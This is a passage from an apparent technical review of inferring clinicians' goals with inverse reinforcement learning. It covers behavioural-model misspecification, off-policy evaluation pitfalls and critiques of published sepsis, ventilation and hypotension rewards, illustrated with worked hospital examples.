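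The assumptions have to restrict how people decide as well as what they want. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives a recent example with data on choices between pairs of options:

log odds of choosing i over j = default + attention × (reward of i − reward of j)

For any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults fits the choices perfectly. Clinicians might think waiting is better than the drug by 1, but have a default of 2.39 towards the drug because a protocol recommends it. With attention at 1, their log odds of giving the drug are 2.39 − 1 = 1.39, so they give it in 80% of cases. A larger neural network, more data of the same kind or a prior over rewards can't resolve this ambiguity by itself. If the analyst rules out defaults, they can tell from the choices which option in each pair the person prefers, but not by how much, because a weak preference with high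 attention can produce the same choices as a strong preference with low attention.

### Learning biases where the goal is known

Analysts can also study decisions in which the person's goal is clear. Rawat and Rust describe a study of tennis serves in which the server's reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the server's beliefs, the choice of serve then reveals what the server believes about the chances of success. In the opening example, an analyst who knew that the clinicians' weight was 6.93 could divide 1.39 by that weight and find that they thought the drug raised the chance of normal pressure by only 0.2.

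In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the whole planner this way. Their simulated people moved around a grid with good and bad locations. Some gave in to small rewards along the way, some over- or underestimated the risk of slipping, and some planned only a few steps ahead. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate a person's planning on grids where they knew the reward. They then froze the network and searched for the rewards that would make it reproduce the person's behaviour on other grids.

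A second version used no known rewards. It learned the planner and the rewards together, while pushing the planner towards optimal behaviour. Both versions assume that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks. This assumption alone can't exclude the mirror-image planner, which is just as consistent, so the first version also needs the known rewards and the second needs the push towards optimality.

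Learning the planner sometimes gave better rewards than assuming the wrong bias, but this gain was much smaller than the loss from using a neural network to approximate exact planning. That loss reflects the networks available in 2019, and Shah and colleagues expected their method to improve as networks did.

Finding tasks with known goals may be the harder problem in a hospital. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, point out that researchers who ask people about their rewards, or infer them from behaviour, already rely on assumptions about how people report and choose. A hospital could score clinicians on whether simulated patients survive, but clinicians might plan differently with real patients. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases for different tasks.

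### Intervening instead of observing

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies people who learn by trial and error which option works best but misperceive some of the results. Suppose a clinician overlooks two in every seven recoveries, so the drug seems to work 50% of the time and waiting 21%. An observer who sees only the clinician's choices can never distinguish this clinician from an accurate one at a hospital where those are the true rates, because both produce every possible sequence of choices with the same probability.

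Hospital records are more informative than this because they usually include outcomes. In the simulations by Biechy and colleagues, an observer who also saw the outcomes could tell the two apart. The theorem is more worrying when the record omits the outcome the clinician is judging by, such as how comfortable the patient seems.

An observer can detect confirmation bias, in which people discount failures that contradict what they already believe, by making one option fail repeatedly. A biased person keeps choosing it after an unbiased person would have given up. In simulations, 16 failures in a row were enough to tell the two apart about 95% of the time. When the observer had to wait for the person to pick the option instead of forcing the choice, the test took 27 rounds. The test doesn't work on the clinician who overlooks recoveries, because that clinician sees failures correctly.

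No hospital could make a drug fail 16 times to test a doctor. Biechy and colleagues say that researchers should never fabricate outcomes and that safe tests need consent and low stakes, which in medicine probably means using a simulator.

Intervention also doesn't overcome Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem by itself, because the analyst in the theorem already knows what the person would do in every situation, including staged ones. Biechy and colleagues can identify the bias because they consider only two ways of deciding, which is a strong assumption about the planner.

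### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Most analysts choose a standard behavioural model and hope that it is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors in the model are harmless when the analyst has unlimited data. Their weaker criterion requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward. The stricter one requires both rewards to rank all policies in the same order, which matters when the best policy isn't available.

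| Assumed model | When the best policies are certain to be right | When the whole ranking is certain to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | Only if the model is exactly right and the person uses every optimal action | Never |
| Softmax choice as in Bayesian IRL | If the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | If the model is right except for the temperature |
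| Softmax choice as in maximum causal entropy IRL | In some other cases too, but with no simple description | If the model is right except for the temperature |

The Bayesian version of softmax is fairly safe for finding the best treatment, because the person's choices don't need to follow the softmax formula as long as they choose the best action more often than any other.

A wrong model of the decision-maker can misrank patients even when it recommends the right treatment for each of them. Suppose clinicians care equally about patients seen by day and at night, but give the drug in 80% of cases by day and, because they are tired, in 60% at night. A softmax model with one fixed temperature correctly recommends the drug for everyone. But the log odds at night are 0.41, so the inferred weight on normal pressure is 1.01 at night, compared with 3.47 by day. If the hospital ran short of the drug,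 an adviser using these weights would reserve it for daytime patients.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even by the weaker criterion. Each model leaves some ambiguity in the reward, such as potential shaping, and that ambiguity is harmless only for the discount factor and transition probabilities the analyst used. Skalse and Abate find the result for discounting surprising and troubling, since analysts typically choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily and often can't check it afterwards.

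For example, suppose clinicians give 80% of patients a preventive treatment that has a penalty of 1 and produces a benefit ten hours later. If they discount by a factor of 0.95 per hour, the benefit must be worth 3.99 to them. An analyst who assumes a factor of 0.9 would infer a value of 6.84. Now suppose another treatment produces the same benefit immediately, with a penalty of 5. An adviser using the analyst's estimate would recommend it, although the clinicians would consider it worse than doing nothing.

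These negative results require exact agreement about the best policies and allow rewards of any form. Skalse and Abate expect that nearly correct values would give similar policies, but they don't analyse how similar. Restricting the possible rewards can remove the problem. The analyst in the opening example had only one weight to estimate, so assuming a success rate of 0.7 instead of 0.5 halved the weight without changing which action looked better.

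### How far a small error can spread

Research on errors of limited size gives reasons for both caution and reassurance. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) measures the error in a behavioural model by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the person's true policy. KL divergence is the average difference between the log probabilities that the true policy and the model assign to the person's choices, and it is zero when they agree exactly.

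They show that when actions are continuous, such as drug doses, a slightly wrong model of the decision-maker can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any set of records and any assumed model, they construct a person whose true policy is as close to the model as one likes, in every state and for every reward, and whose most likely actions are the recorded ones. The squared error in the inferred reward is still more than half the largest possible squared distance between two candidate rewards, so it has no limit if the candidate rewards are unbounded.

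The construction makes the person unusually likely to choose the exact actions in the records. Suppose one recorded dose is 0.137. A clinician with very different goals could match the assumed model at almost every dose but have a narrow spike in probability at 0.137. The spike is so narrow that it hardly changes the KL divergence, but it makes the recorded dose far more likely. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since the person's bias would have to favor exactly the recorded doses and almost disappear at nearby doses.

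The reassuring result rules out such spikes. It assumes that the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in the reward parameters, meaning that it curves downwards by at least some amount c. An action that has started to become less likely as a parameter rises can't become more likely again later. Under this assumption, for true parameters θ* and inferred parameters θ̃,

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

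The divergence is an average over the states the person visits, calculated at the true reward. Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation problem that violates the assumption, but many of the biases they tested appeared to satisfy it.

In the opening example, the clinicians give the drug in 80% of cases, while the analyst's model predicts 94% at the true weight of 6.93, a divergence of about 0.115. If the weight must lie between 0 and 7, then c is about 0.0064 and the bound on the squared error is about 36. The actual squared error is 12. The bound holds but isn't much help, since it allows the weight to be wrong by 6 on a scale of 7. Because the bound is on the squared error, halving the divergence reduces the largest error the bound allows by only about 30%.

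Hong and colleagues also derive limits on the divergence when a person discounts the future too heavily or has false beliefs about transitions. The limits are proportional to the size of the person's mistake, but the multiplier can be very large. With two actions, rewards of up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, a total error of 0.01 in the transition probabilities allows a divergence of up to 4, about 35 times the divergence in the opening example.

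These bounds are consistent with Skalse and Abate's negative results because Hong and colleagues assume that the right behavioural model would identify the reward uniquely. This assumption removes the ambiguity that makes a wrong discount factor so damaging in Skalse and Abate's analysis. A hospital that wants to rely on the bounds must therefore first make sure the assumption holds.

Experiments suggest that errors often stay smaller than the bounds allow. In one, ten people tried to land a spacecraft on a pad in a computer game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a behaviour clone on all the players' flights and treated it as the true human policy. They tried to infer the pad's position using assumed models that ranged from near-optimal flying to the clone itself. The closer the model was to the clone, the smaller the error.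 However, the reward had only one unknown, the pad's position, whereas a clinician's goals have several components that may be hard to separate.

### When irrational behaviour is more informative

Predictable mistakes can make goals easier to infer. In a simulation by Chan, Critch and Dragan, a driver has to merge into traffic. A driver who plans well ahead merges between two cars however much they value speed, so an observer learns almost nothing about that preference from the manoeuvre. Among drivers who plan only a few steps ahead, those who care a lot about speed leave the road to overtake, while those who care less merge.

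The simulation had four possible rewards, so an observer who identified the right one with certainty would gain log 4, or about 1.39 nats, of information. Observers who knew how far ahead the driver planned gained 0.70 nats when the driver planned three steps ahead, 0.56 for five steps and only 0.004 for seven. Softmax noise can also make the reward easier to infer, as the earlier comparison of optimal and softmax experts showed.

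The researchers also used 20 small, randomly generated problems to test eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, excessive faith in one's control over events, and several kinds of short-sightedness. For all but one kind, some level of irrationality revealed the reward better than perfect rationality did, given enough data. But only specific levels helped, and extreme ones often made inference worse.

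An observer must know about the irrationality to benefit from it. Using an ordinary softmax model for people with other biases could give worse results than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. A rough model of the bias was often enough, since assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength still worked better than softmax in many cases.

The same is true in the opening example. An analyst might know that clinicians underestimate the drug, but think they put its success rate at 0.55 when they actually put it at 0.5. That analyst would infer a weight of 5.55, which is much closer to the true 6.93 than the 3.47 inferred by assuming that clinicians know the real rate. But all of this evidence comes from simulations, and real clinicians may have several biases at once.

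### Options the person did not have

A behavioural model can also be wrong about which options people considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

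Suppose the hospital's list of medicines includes a better drug, which restores normal pressure with probability 0.9, but the ward never has it in stock. The clinicians give the old drug to 80% of patients and wait with the rest, so 62% are expected to recover. An analyst who thinks all three options were available compares this with the 63.3% expected from choosing among them at random. The clinicians seem to do slightly worse than chance, so the fitted weight on normal pressure is about −0.2.

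The result is much worse if the records include only patients who received a drug. The analyst then assumes that the clinicians were choosing between the two drugs, and in every record they seem to have picked the less effective one. A more negative weight always fits the records better, so the analyst concludes that the clinicians are determined to keep blood pressure low.

Freedman and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated 24 cases of each type of mistake. They measured the average reward lost compared with using the person's real options. The loss was close to zero when the best option was on both the real list and the assumed one. It was 0.23 when the assumed list contained all the real options and a better one that the person didn't have. It was 2.06 when the assumed list also left out some of the real options, as with the treated patients above. The median loss was zero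 for every type of mistake, so the high average came from a few cases with very large losses.

Based on these results, they suggest erring towards a longer list of assumed options, which makes the person's choice less likely to look like the worst one available. But a longer list can still do harm, as with the out-of-stock drug, so analysts also need to check which options were actually available, for example from pharmacy stock records.

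### Short records and long-term plans

Many sensible actions look pointless or unpleasant until their purpose is clear. A physiotherapist may put a patient through weeks of painful exercises so that the patient can walk again. If the record covers only the first week, it ends before the patient can walk, and a reward function fitted to it may assign value to the exercises themselves.

Steinhardt and Evans point out that large datasets more often contain short records of many people than long records of a few. On a given day, some patients on a ward may be taking a high dose of steroids and others a low one. Their doctors may disagree about the right dose, or they may all start patients on a high dose and gradually reduce it. A longer record for each patient would distinguish these explanations.

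But longer records don't help if the behavioural model can't represent the plan. Steinhardt and Evans simulated Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task and leaves it until the last one. They first modelled her as optimal apart from softmax noise. After six days, this model gave a very high probability that she didn't care about the task. When she finally did it, the estimate went back to roughly where it had started, because the model treated the whole sequence as noise. A second model allowed that Alice might give too much weight to immediate unpleasantness, and it never gave a high probability that she didn't care.

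Comparing how well models predict decisions may not reveal the mistake either. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the real goal could predict all of them, but it may score below 99% if it is slightly wrong about how the work leads to the goal. Steinhardt and Evans suggest focusing on the predictions most closely tied to the reward. In this case, the analyst could look at what the person does when a shortcut to the goal appears, since someone who enjoyed the work would ignore it.

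## Testing a learned policy or reward

An analyst can test an inferred reward in six main ways. The easiest tests need only the existing records and can expose bad data or a badly fitted model. They can't confirm that the reward matches what clinicians want, because every reward in the feasible set fits those records equally well.

### Held-out decisions and calibration

The analyst sets some patients aside before fitting the model, then checks how much probability the model assigns to the decisions their clinicians made. All of a patient's decisions must go into the same group, because decisions from one stay resemble each other. The usual score is the average log-likelihood per decision. In the running example, clinicians give the drug in 80% of cases. A model that predicts 80% scores −0.500, one that predicts 70% scores −0.526, and one that predicts 50% scores −0.693.

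A model that predicts a 70% chance of treatment for a group of patients, when clinicians treat 80% of them, scores almost as well as the correct model. Analysts should therefore also check calibration, which would reveal the difference.

A behaviour clone trained on the same patients is a useful benchmark for a reward model. The clone can fit almost any pattern in the decisions, while the reward model can fit only patterns that follow from its features and behavioural model. If the reward model scores much worse, clinicians are probably responding to something it leaves out. If it scores equally well, it describes current practice well, but so does every other reward on the line 0.4w − c = 1.39, since they all score −0.500.

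### Recovering a known reward

In a simulation, the analyst chooses the reward, generates decisions from it and checks whether the method can recover it. Potential shaping can change a reward's numbers without changing behaviour, so it makes more sense to compare the behaviour that the true and inferred rewards predict in a new environment than to compare their numbers.

Simulated clinicians usually follow the behavioural model that the method assumes, so passing a test on them shows that the method works when its assumptions hold. A harder test would hide the severity of illness from the method, or give the simulated clinicians different goals, while using no more records than the hospital has. If hiding severity makes the method wrongly infer that clinicians want low blood pressure, the analyst will know to look for that error in the real results.

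### Stability

The analyst can also refit the reward with a different time step, patient grouping, anchor action or random starting point and check whether the conclusions change. Changes in the weights matter less, because a new anchor always changes them. In the earlier example of hourly decisions, switching the anchor changed the forecast for a better drug from a rise in use to a fall, so the records can't support either forecast.

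A conclusion can hold across every version of the analysis and still be wrong. If doctors respond to how a patient looks and the database doesn't record it, every version will be missing that information.

### Predicting the response to a change

A reward should predict what clinicians will do when their options change, which a cloned policy can't do. To test this, the analyst fits the reward to records from before the change, updates the model of how patients respond to treatment, and writes down a forecast before looking at the later decisions.

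Suppose the hospital gets the drug that restores normal pressure with probability 0.9. The outcome-only reward predicts that clinicians will use it in 89% of cases, the reward with a drug penalty of 1 predicts 93%, and a clone still predicts 80%. If clinicians then use the drug in 93% of 1,000 independent decisions, the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points, which is small enough to reject both the clone and the outcome-only reward.

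New guidelines provide a weaker test than new drugs. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign, for example, issued a new edition of its international sepsis guidelines in 2016, within the period that MIMIC-IV covers. A guideline changes what clinicians believe, or what their colleagues expect of them, without changing what a drug does. A model with fixed goals and fixed treatment effects would therefore predict no response to the guideline, and if clinicians did respond, the model's error wouldn't show that the original reward was wrong.

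### Review by clinicians

A doctor would quickly reject a reward that favours low blood pressure, but expert review is less useful for choosing between plausible rewards. The outcome-only reward and the one with a drug cost both look sensible, yet they predict 59% and 40% use of the weaker drug, respectively. Researchers could make the test harder by mixing the fitted reward with decoys, such as one fitted to shuffled decisions, and not telling the reviewers which is which.

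Clinicians can also review the treatments a policy recommends. In *Delphi* (Tao, Qin and colleagues, 2026), eight intensive-care physicians rated decisions for 50 sepsis patients without knowing whether they came from a program or from the doctors who had treated the patients. The reviewers said they would adopt 83.75% of the program's decisions and 78% of the doctors'. They rated the program's safety at 5.01 out of 7 and the doctors' at 4.54. However, a language model had written explanations for the program's choices, and the reviewers may have been responding partly to those. Such ratings also don't show whether patients would have done better.

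### Off-policy evaluation

Off-policy evaluation estimates how patients would have done under a different policy, using records of what clinicians actually did. The most common approach is importance weighting. It looks for patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy, and gives each of them a weight to make up for similar patients whose treatment didn't match:

weight of a stay = Π π_new(a|s) / π_b(a|s), multiplied over all its decisions

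Here π_b is the behaviour policy. The estimated value is the average of the weight times the outcome over all stays. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) compares this to picking out the stays in which the patient received the recommended treatment.

Suppose clinicians make ten decisions for each of 1,000 patients and give the drug 80% of the time at every step. The new policy always gives it. Any patient who missed a dose gets a weight of zero. About 107 patients (0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%) received every dose, and each gets a weight of 1/0.8¹⁰, or 9.3. If 80 of them survived, the estimated survival rate under the new policy is 80 × 9.3 / 1,000, or about 75%.

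Now suppose the analyst's model estimates the treatment rate as 0.7 instead of 0.8, the same small error that barely affected the log-likelihood. The weight becomes 1/0.7¹⁰, or 35.4, and the estimated survival rate is 283%.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients, which brings the estimate back to 75%, but it can't correct errors that differ between patients. Suppose half the patients are mildly ill and half severely ill, and that with continuous treatment 90% of the mild cases and 50% of the severe ones would survive. The true value of always treating is then 70%. If the model has the right treatment rate for mild cases but uses 0.7 for severe ones, the severe cases get nearly four times the weight and the estimate falls to 58%. If it makes the error on the mild cases instead, the estimate rises to 82%.

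*Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) found that poorly calibrated behaviour policies could make estimates of a policy's value highly inaccurate, even in a simple navigation task. On its medical data, the best calibrated model was also the simplest, a nearest-neighbour method that predicts a clinician's action from how clinicians treated the most similar patients in the data.

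### When the weights are right and the answer is wrong

Good calibration isn't enough to evaluate a treatment that nobody received. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) applied weighted importance sampling to sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, with four different models of the behaviour policy. The results suggested that never giving drugs might be better than what the physicians did.

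For example, suppose half of 1,000 patients are mildly ill and half are severely ill. At each of ten steps, clinicians treat the mildly ill 10% of the time and the severely ill 80% of the time. About 174 mildly ill patients will go untreated throughout, but almost certainly no severely ill patients will. If 95% of the untreated patients survive, weighted importance sampling gives "never treat" a survival rate of 95%. If every severely ill patient would have died without treatment, the true rate is 47.5%.

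*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) gives a similar reason for not using off-policy evaluation at all. If a policy withholds treatment from critical patients, the evaluation gives almost no weight to the records of those who died, which contain most of the negative rewards.

Hidden context can also ruin the estimate, even when the behaviour policy is perfectly calibrated. In the earlier two-treatment example, doctors gave B to the 75% of patients who needed it, based on a blood pressure reading that the record omits, and every patient recovered. If we use these records to evaluate a policy of giving everyone B, each patient who got B has a weight of 1/0.75, and the estimated success rate is 100%. The true rate is 75%. The estimate for giving everyone A is also 100%, but the true rate is 25%.

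Doubly robust estimators start from an outcome model's prediction and use importance weights to correct its errors. In the running example, always giving the drug would restore normal pressure in 70% of cases. Suppose the outcome model predicts 60%, and the behaviour model estimates the treatment rate as 70% when it is actually 80%. Importance weighting alone gives 80%, while the doubly robust estimate is 0.6 + 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.6)/0.7, or about 71%. If either model were exactly right, the doubly robust estimate would be right, given enough data. But in the two-treatment example, neither model can be right if it omits blood pressure.

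Tao and colleagues found that a policy's estimated value can depend heavily on the estimator. They evaluated the AI Clinician, a sepsis program that Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018, after sorting patients into 750 clusters. Weighted importance sampling gave it a value of 0.94, but capping the largest weights lowered the value to −0.84. Capping doesn't change the policy, so a few heavily weighted patients must have produced most of the original score. A doubly robust estimate was 0.12. With 100 clusters, the capped estimate was 0.82, but evaluation error may not explain all of the difference from −0.84, because changing the clusters also changes the policy.

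*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), a reply to critics of the AI Clinician, accepts that little can be inferred where the program and the clinicians disagree, whichever was right. A hospital would most want advice on those decisions.

Running the same evaluation on obviously bad policies helps test the evaluation itself. An estimator that prefers never treating sepsis, for example, would fail this check. Luo (2025), in *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, recommends comparing learned policies with supervised learning and simple rules, and used such a check to choose an evaluation method for insulin dosing.

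An analyst who uses an inferred reward to train a policy should evaluate the policy on a different outcome, such as survival. A high score on the same reward shows only that the policy is good at earning that reward.

### A reward for ventilation and sedation

Yu and colleagues studied ventilator use in 707 MIMIC-III admissions in which patients received the sedative propofol. They divided the records into ten-minute steps. At each step, the clinician chose whether to ventilate the patient and which of four levels of propofol to use. The researchers first tried Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning algorithm, which failed to converge, and then used Bayesian IRL to estimate the seven weights.

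The largest weights were 0.28 for time on the ventilator and 0.26 for keeping vital signs in a normal range. The weight for putting a patient back on the ventilator was only 0.02. Yu and colleagues conclude that doctors care most about keeping vital signs stable and avoiding extra hours of ventilation. However, their printed formula adds the ventilation term instead of subtracting it, which would reward staying on the ventilator.

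On 141 held-out admissions, the learned policy matched 53.9% of the doctors' actions, while a policy trained with all seven reward weights equal matched 53.5%. The two sets of weights are very different, so the test provides almost no evidence for the learned priorities. The test can rule out some rewards, because policies trained with three randomly chosen sets of weights matched only 14% to 24% of actions, even though all three sets were closer to equal weights than the learned set was.

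The learned policy matched 99.7% of ventilation decisions, but patients rarely go on or off a ventilator in any given ten minutes, so a model that repeats the last action would also be right nearly every time. The policy matched 54.2% of sedation decisions. It matched more of them for patients who needed a breathing tube more than once (63.4%), whose treatment the researchers considered worse, than for patients whose treatment they classed as expert (44.5%).

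### A reward for sepsis

In *Deep inverse reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment*, Yu, Ren and Liu (2019) used a small decision-tree model to find the variables that best predicted death, then used IRL to estimate how much weight each should have in the reward. They singled out the partial pressure of oxygen in the blood and prothrombin time, which measures how long blood takes to clot.

Yu and Huang (2023) describe the method in more detail in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*. They used data from 14,012 MIMIC-III patients, one-hour steps and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The reward scores hourly changes in the two variables and in standard measures such as SOFA, which rates organ failure.

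Part of this reward therefore comes from which patients died, not from what clinicians did. That may make it more useful, but a good predictor of death isn't necessarily a good goal. For example, extra oxygen can raise blood oxygen without treating the infection.

Yu and Huang report, based on off-policy evaluation, that their policy would reduce mortality by a large margin. They also introduce an estimator that compares each estimated value with the average of the earlier ones to reduce random variation. Under their formula, the estimator's expected value generally differs from the policy's true value, so its estimates can vary less without being more accurate.

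In *Smart Imitator*, Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025) used clinical rules to pick out poor treatment decisions, trained better and worse policies, and inferred a reward from the differences between them. They estimate that their method lowers sepsis mortality by 19.6% compared with the best competing method but, like the evidence in earlier work, this estimate comes entirely from old records.

### A reward for low blood pressure

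The most thoroughly tested of these early clinical rewards comes from *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management* (Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, 2020), which used records from 16,502 MIMIC-III patients, divided into half-hour steps. The paper adapted adversarial IRL to work without trying out treatments. Its program simulated the result of an action by looking up similar patients who had received it. Training started from a policy cloned from the clinicians' decisions, so that the learned policy would stay close to situations in the records.

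The reward is also readable because it sorts each of five measurements (blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, creatinine and lactate) into low, medium or high, which makes 243 combinations. Training pushed the rewards for most combinations towards zero and left about 73 that mattered. The reward was lowest when patients had low blood pressure, low urine output and a fast heart rate.

The researchers first checked that the method recovered known rewards in two standard toy problems, a grid and a car that has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. On held-out hospital records, the readable version matched 64.4% of clinicians' actions, an unrestricted version 71.1%, and the clone 73.7%. So the readable reward leaves out some of what clinicians respond to.

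A practising intensivist then reviewed the learned rewards. He agreed with the best and worst combinations, and the threshold for low urine output matched his own. The threshold for low blood pressure, about 47 mmHg, was lower than he expected. He also disagreed with some of the intermediate rewards, which sometimes put more weight on creatinine than on blood pressure. These rewards also changed between training runs, while the extremes stayed much the same, so the two tests together are stronger evidence of a weakness than either is alone.

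Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's reward depends only on the patient's condition. They explain that an intensivist who wants to raise a patient's blood pressure also wants to keep the vasopressor dose low, but their reward can't represent that second aim.

### Rewards from discharge summaries

*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) infers goals from doctors' written opinions of how a hospital stay went instead of from their treatment choices. The method therefore doesn't need to assume that clinicians chose well.

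A language model read the discharge summaries for 25,370 sepsis stays in MIMIC-IV and scored each stay from 1 to 5. Scores of 1 and 2 were for patients who died, and 3 to 5 for survivors with increasingly good recoveries. The researchers then trained a neural network to give each step of treatment a reward r(s,a), so that the total R would be higher for the stay with the better score. They started from a standard model of comparisons:

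P(stay i is better than stay j) = exp(R_i) / [exp(R_i) + exp(R_j)]

Training gave more weight to pairs with very different scores and to summaries that said more about sepsis treatment.

Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries themselves. They agreed with the language model about as closely as with one another (0.910 and 0.917 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The learned reward's correlation with the scores was 0.63 on held-out stays. Its correlation with days free of organ support was 0.48, compared with 0.38 for a reward based only on survival. When the researchers shuffled the scores before training, the correlations with outcomes almost disappeared. The pattern also appeared in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam.

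These checks show that the language model reads summaries much as doctors do and that the reward distinguishes good stays from bad ones, but not that the reward credits the right treatments. Sicker patients tend to get more vasopressors and worse summaries, so the reward could penalise vasopressors even where they helped. It did consistently penalise higher doses for less severely ill patients.

Tan and colleagues also trained a policy on the reward and measured how far each patient's recorded doses were from its recommendations. Patients whose gap was one standard deviation larger had about 1.6 times the odds of death, after adjustment for age, initial severity and other factors. But a policy of never giving drugs could pass this test too, because the gap would then equal the dose, and the sickest patients usually get the highest doses. Adjusting for initial severity doesn't account for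 patients who get worse later.

The researchers found only weak associations for a policy that chose doses at random, but that comparison doesn't settle the matter, because the average gap between a random dose and the recorded one can't rise steadily with the recorded dose, as the gap from a never-treat policy does. With dose levels from 0 to 4, the average gap is 2 both for patients who got nothing and for those who got the maximum.

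Tan and colleagues decided against off-policy evaluation because they had trained each policy on a different reward, so the values wouldn't be comparable. They could have compared survival under each policy instead, though the problems with importance weights would remain. They describe their results as associations, not evidence of cause and effect.

### Close copies that respond the wrong way

A policy can copy clinicians closely and still respond badly to a sicker patient. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) compares two sepsis models trained on MIMIC-III. One predicts each dose from the patient's condition and earlier treatment. The other isn't given earlier treatment as an input, and its training combines imitation with an estimate of long-term value.

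The first model was the better copy, with a mean squared error of 0.0098 compared with 0.0742. It also did slightly better on fitted Q-evaluation, an off-policy method that estimates values by repeated regression instead of importance weights.

Ren and Liao then changed the patients' lactate readings while keeping everything else the same. High lactate is a sign of shock, and guidelines recommend using it to guide treatment. As lactate rose, the second model increased treatment by about 10%. The better copy reduced it by about 15%, then partly reversed the reduction at extreme lactate values. When falling blood pressure came with a faster heart rate and higher lactate, the second model raised the vasopressor dose more steeply than when blood pressure fell alone. The better copy responded almost the same way in both cases, and on MIMIC-IV patients it gave less of the drug when heart rate and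 lactate were also worse.

They attribute this to doctors often withdrawing treatment when a dying patient moves to comfort care. The records don't label these decisions, so the model learns that very high lactate calls for less treatment. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it, because the models differ in several ways and the second one's training put extra emphasis on steps where clinicians gave drugs. Setting a patient's lactate very high while leaving everything else unchanged can also produce a combination of values that no real patient would have.

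This kind of audit can still catch an error that ordinary scores miss, and it needs no new patients. But it can't show that a policy is good, because a crude rule that raises every dose as lactate rises would pass. Ren and Liao say even a policy that passes would need prospective validation, meaning a test on new patients.

### What the published rewards have passed

The table gives the best evidence for each clinical reward and the main reason to doubt it.

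| Reward | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilation and sedation | Matched 53.9% of held-out actions | Equal weights matched 53.5% |
| Sepsis | Off-policy estimates of lower mortality | Such estimates can also favour never treating |
| Low blood pressure | Method recovered known rewards in toy problems; an intensivist agreed with the extremes | Predicted decisions less well than a clone; intermediate rewards were unstable |
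| Discharge summaries | Distinguished good stays from bad ones in two hospitals' data | May give credit to the wrong treatments |

Some of these rewards have at least partly passed tests of fit, simulation and plausibility. None appears to have passed a test of whether it predicts clinicians' decisions after drugs or guidelines change, though such prediction is the main reason to infer a reward. The pruning study and Benac and colleagues' minimum-perturbation work don't fill this gap.

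There also appears to be no published case of a hospital using an inferred reward to advise on current patients. Tan and colleagues worked only with old records and suggest starting with silent deployment, in which nobody treating the patient sees the program's recommendations. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, set out a more careful procedure for learning treatment policies, but they too tested it retrospectively. The closest thing to an exception is a 2023 proof-of-concept trial that used reinforcement learning to control blood sugar in type 2 diabetes, but it tested a treatment policy, not goals inferred from clinicians' decisions.

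Once a program gives advice, clinicians' disagreements with it provide new evidence. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes updating the reward whenever clinicians override a recommendation, until overrides become less common because the program has learned their judgement. But overrides could also decline because clinicians defer to the program. In *Influence of AI Information on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues gave 228 critical care physicians AI advice on six written cases. The physicians' decisions moved towards the advice, but their quality didn't change significantly. A hospital that wants to use agreement as a test should therefore record clinicians' decisions before showing them the recommendation.

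## Acting on an inferred model of what people want

An error in an inferred reward does little harm while a hospital uses the reward only to describe past decisions, but it can do much more once a program uses the reward to choose treatments. For example, two rewards fit the old records equally well but lead to opposite choices about the weaker drug, which raises a patient's chance of recovery by only 0.1. Under the outcome-only reward, which gives recovery a weight of 3.47, giving the drug is worth 0.35 more than waiting. Under the other reward, which gives recovery a weight of 5.97 and subtracts 1 for giving the drug, it is worth 0.40 less.

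A program also makes the same mistake with every patient, whereas clinicians' decisions vary. Suppose a hospital adopts the outcome-only reward, which favours the weaker drug for everyone. The table shows the average value lost per patient relative to always taking the better action. The third column assumes that clinicians follow the advice in half of cases and otherwise decide as before.

| What clinicians really want | Clinicians decide alone | Clinicians get advice | The program acts |
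|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Outcome and drug cost | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

Letting the program act lowers the loss by 0.14 per patient if the outcome-only reward is right, but raises it by 0.24 if the other reward is right. The hospital would need to be at least 63% sure of the outcome-only reward to expect a lower loss on average, and the old records don't support either reward over the other.

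### How optimisation finds the errors in a reward

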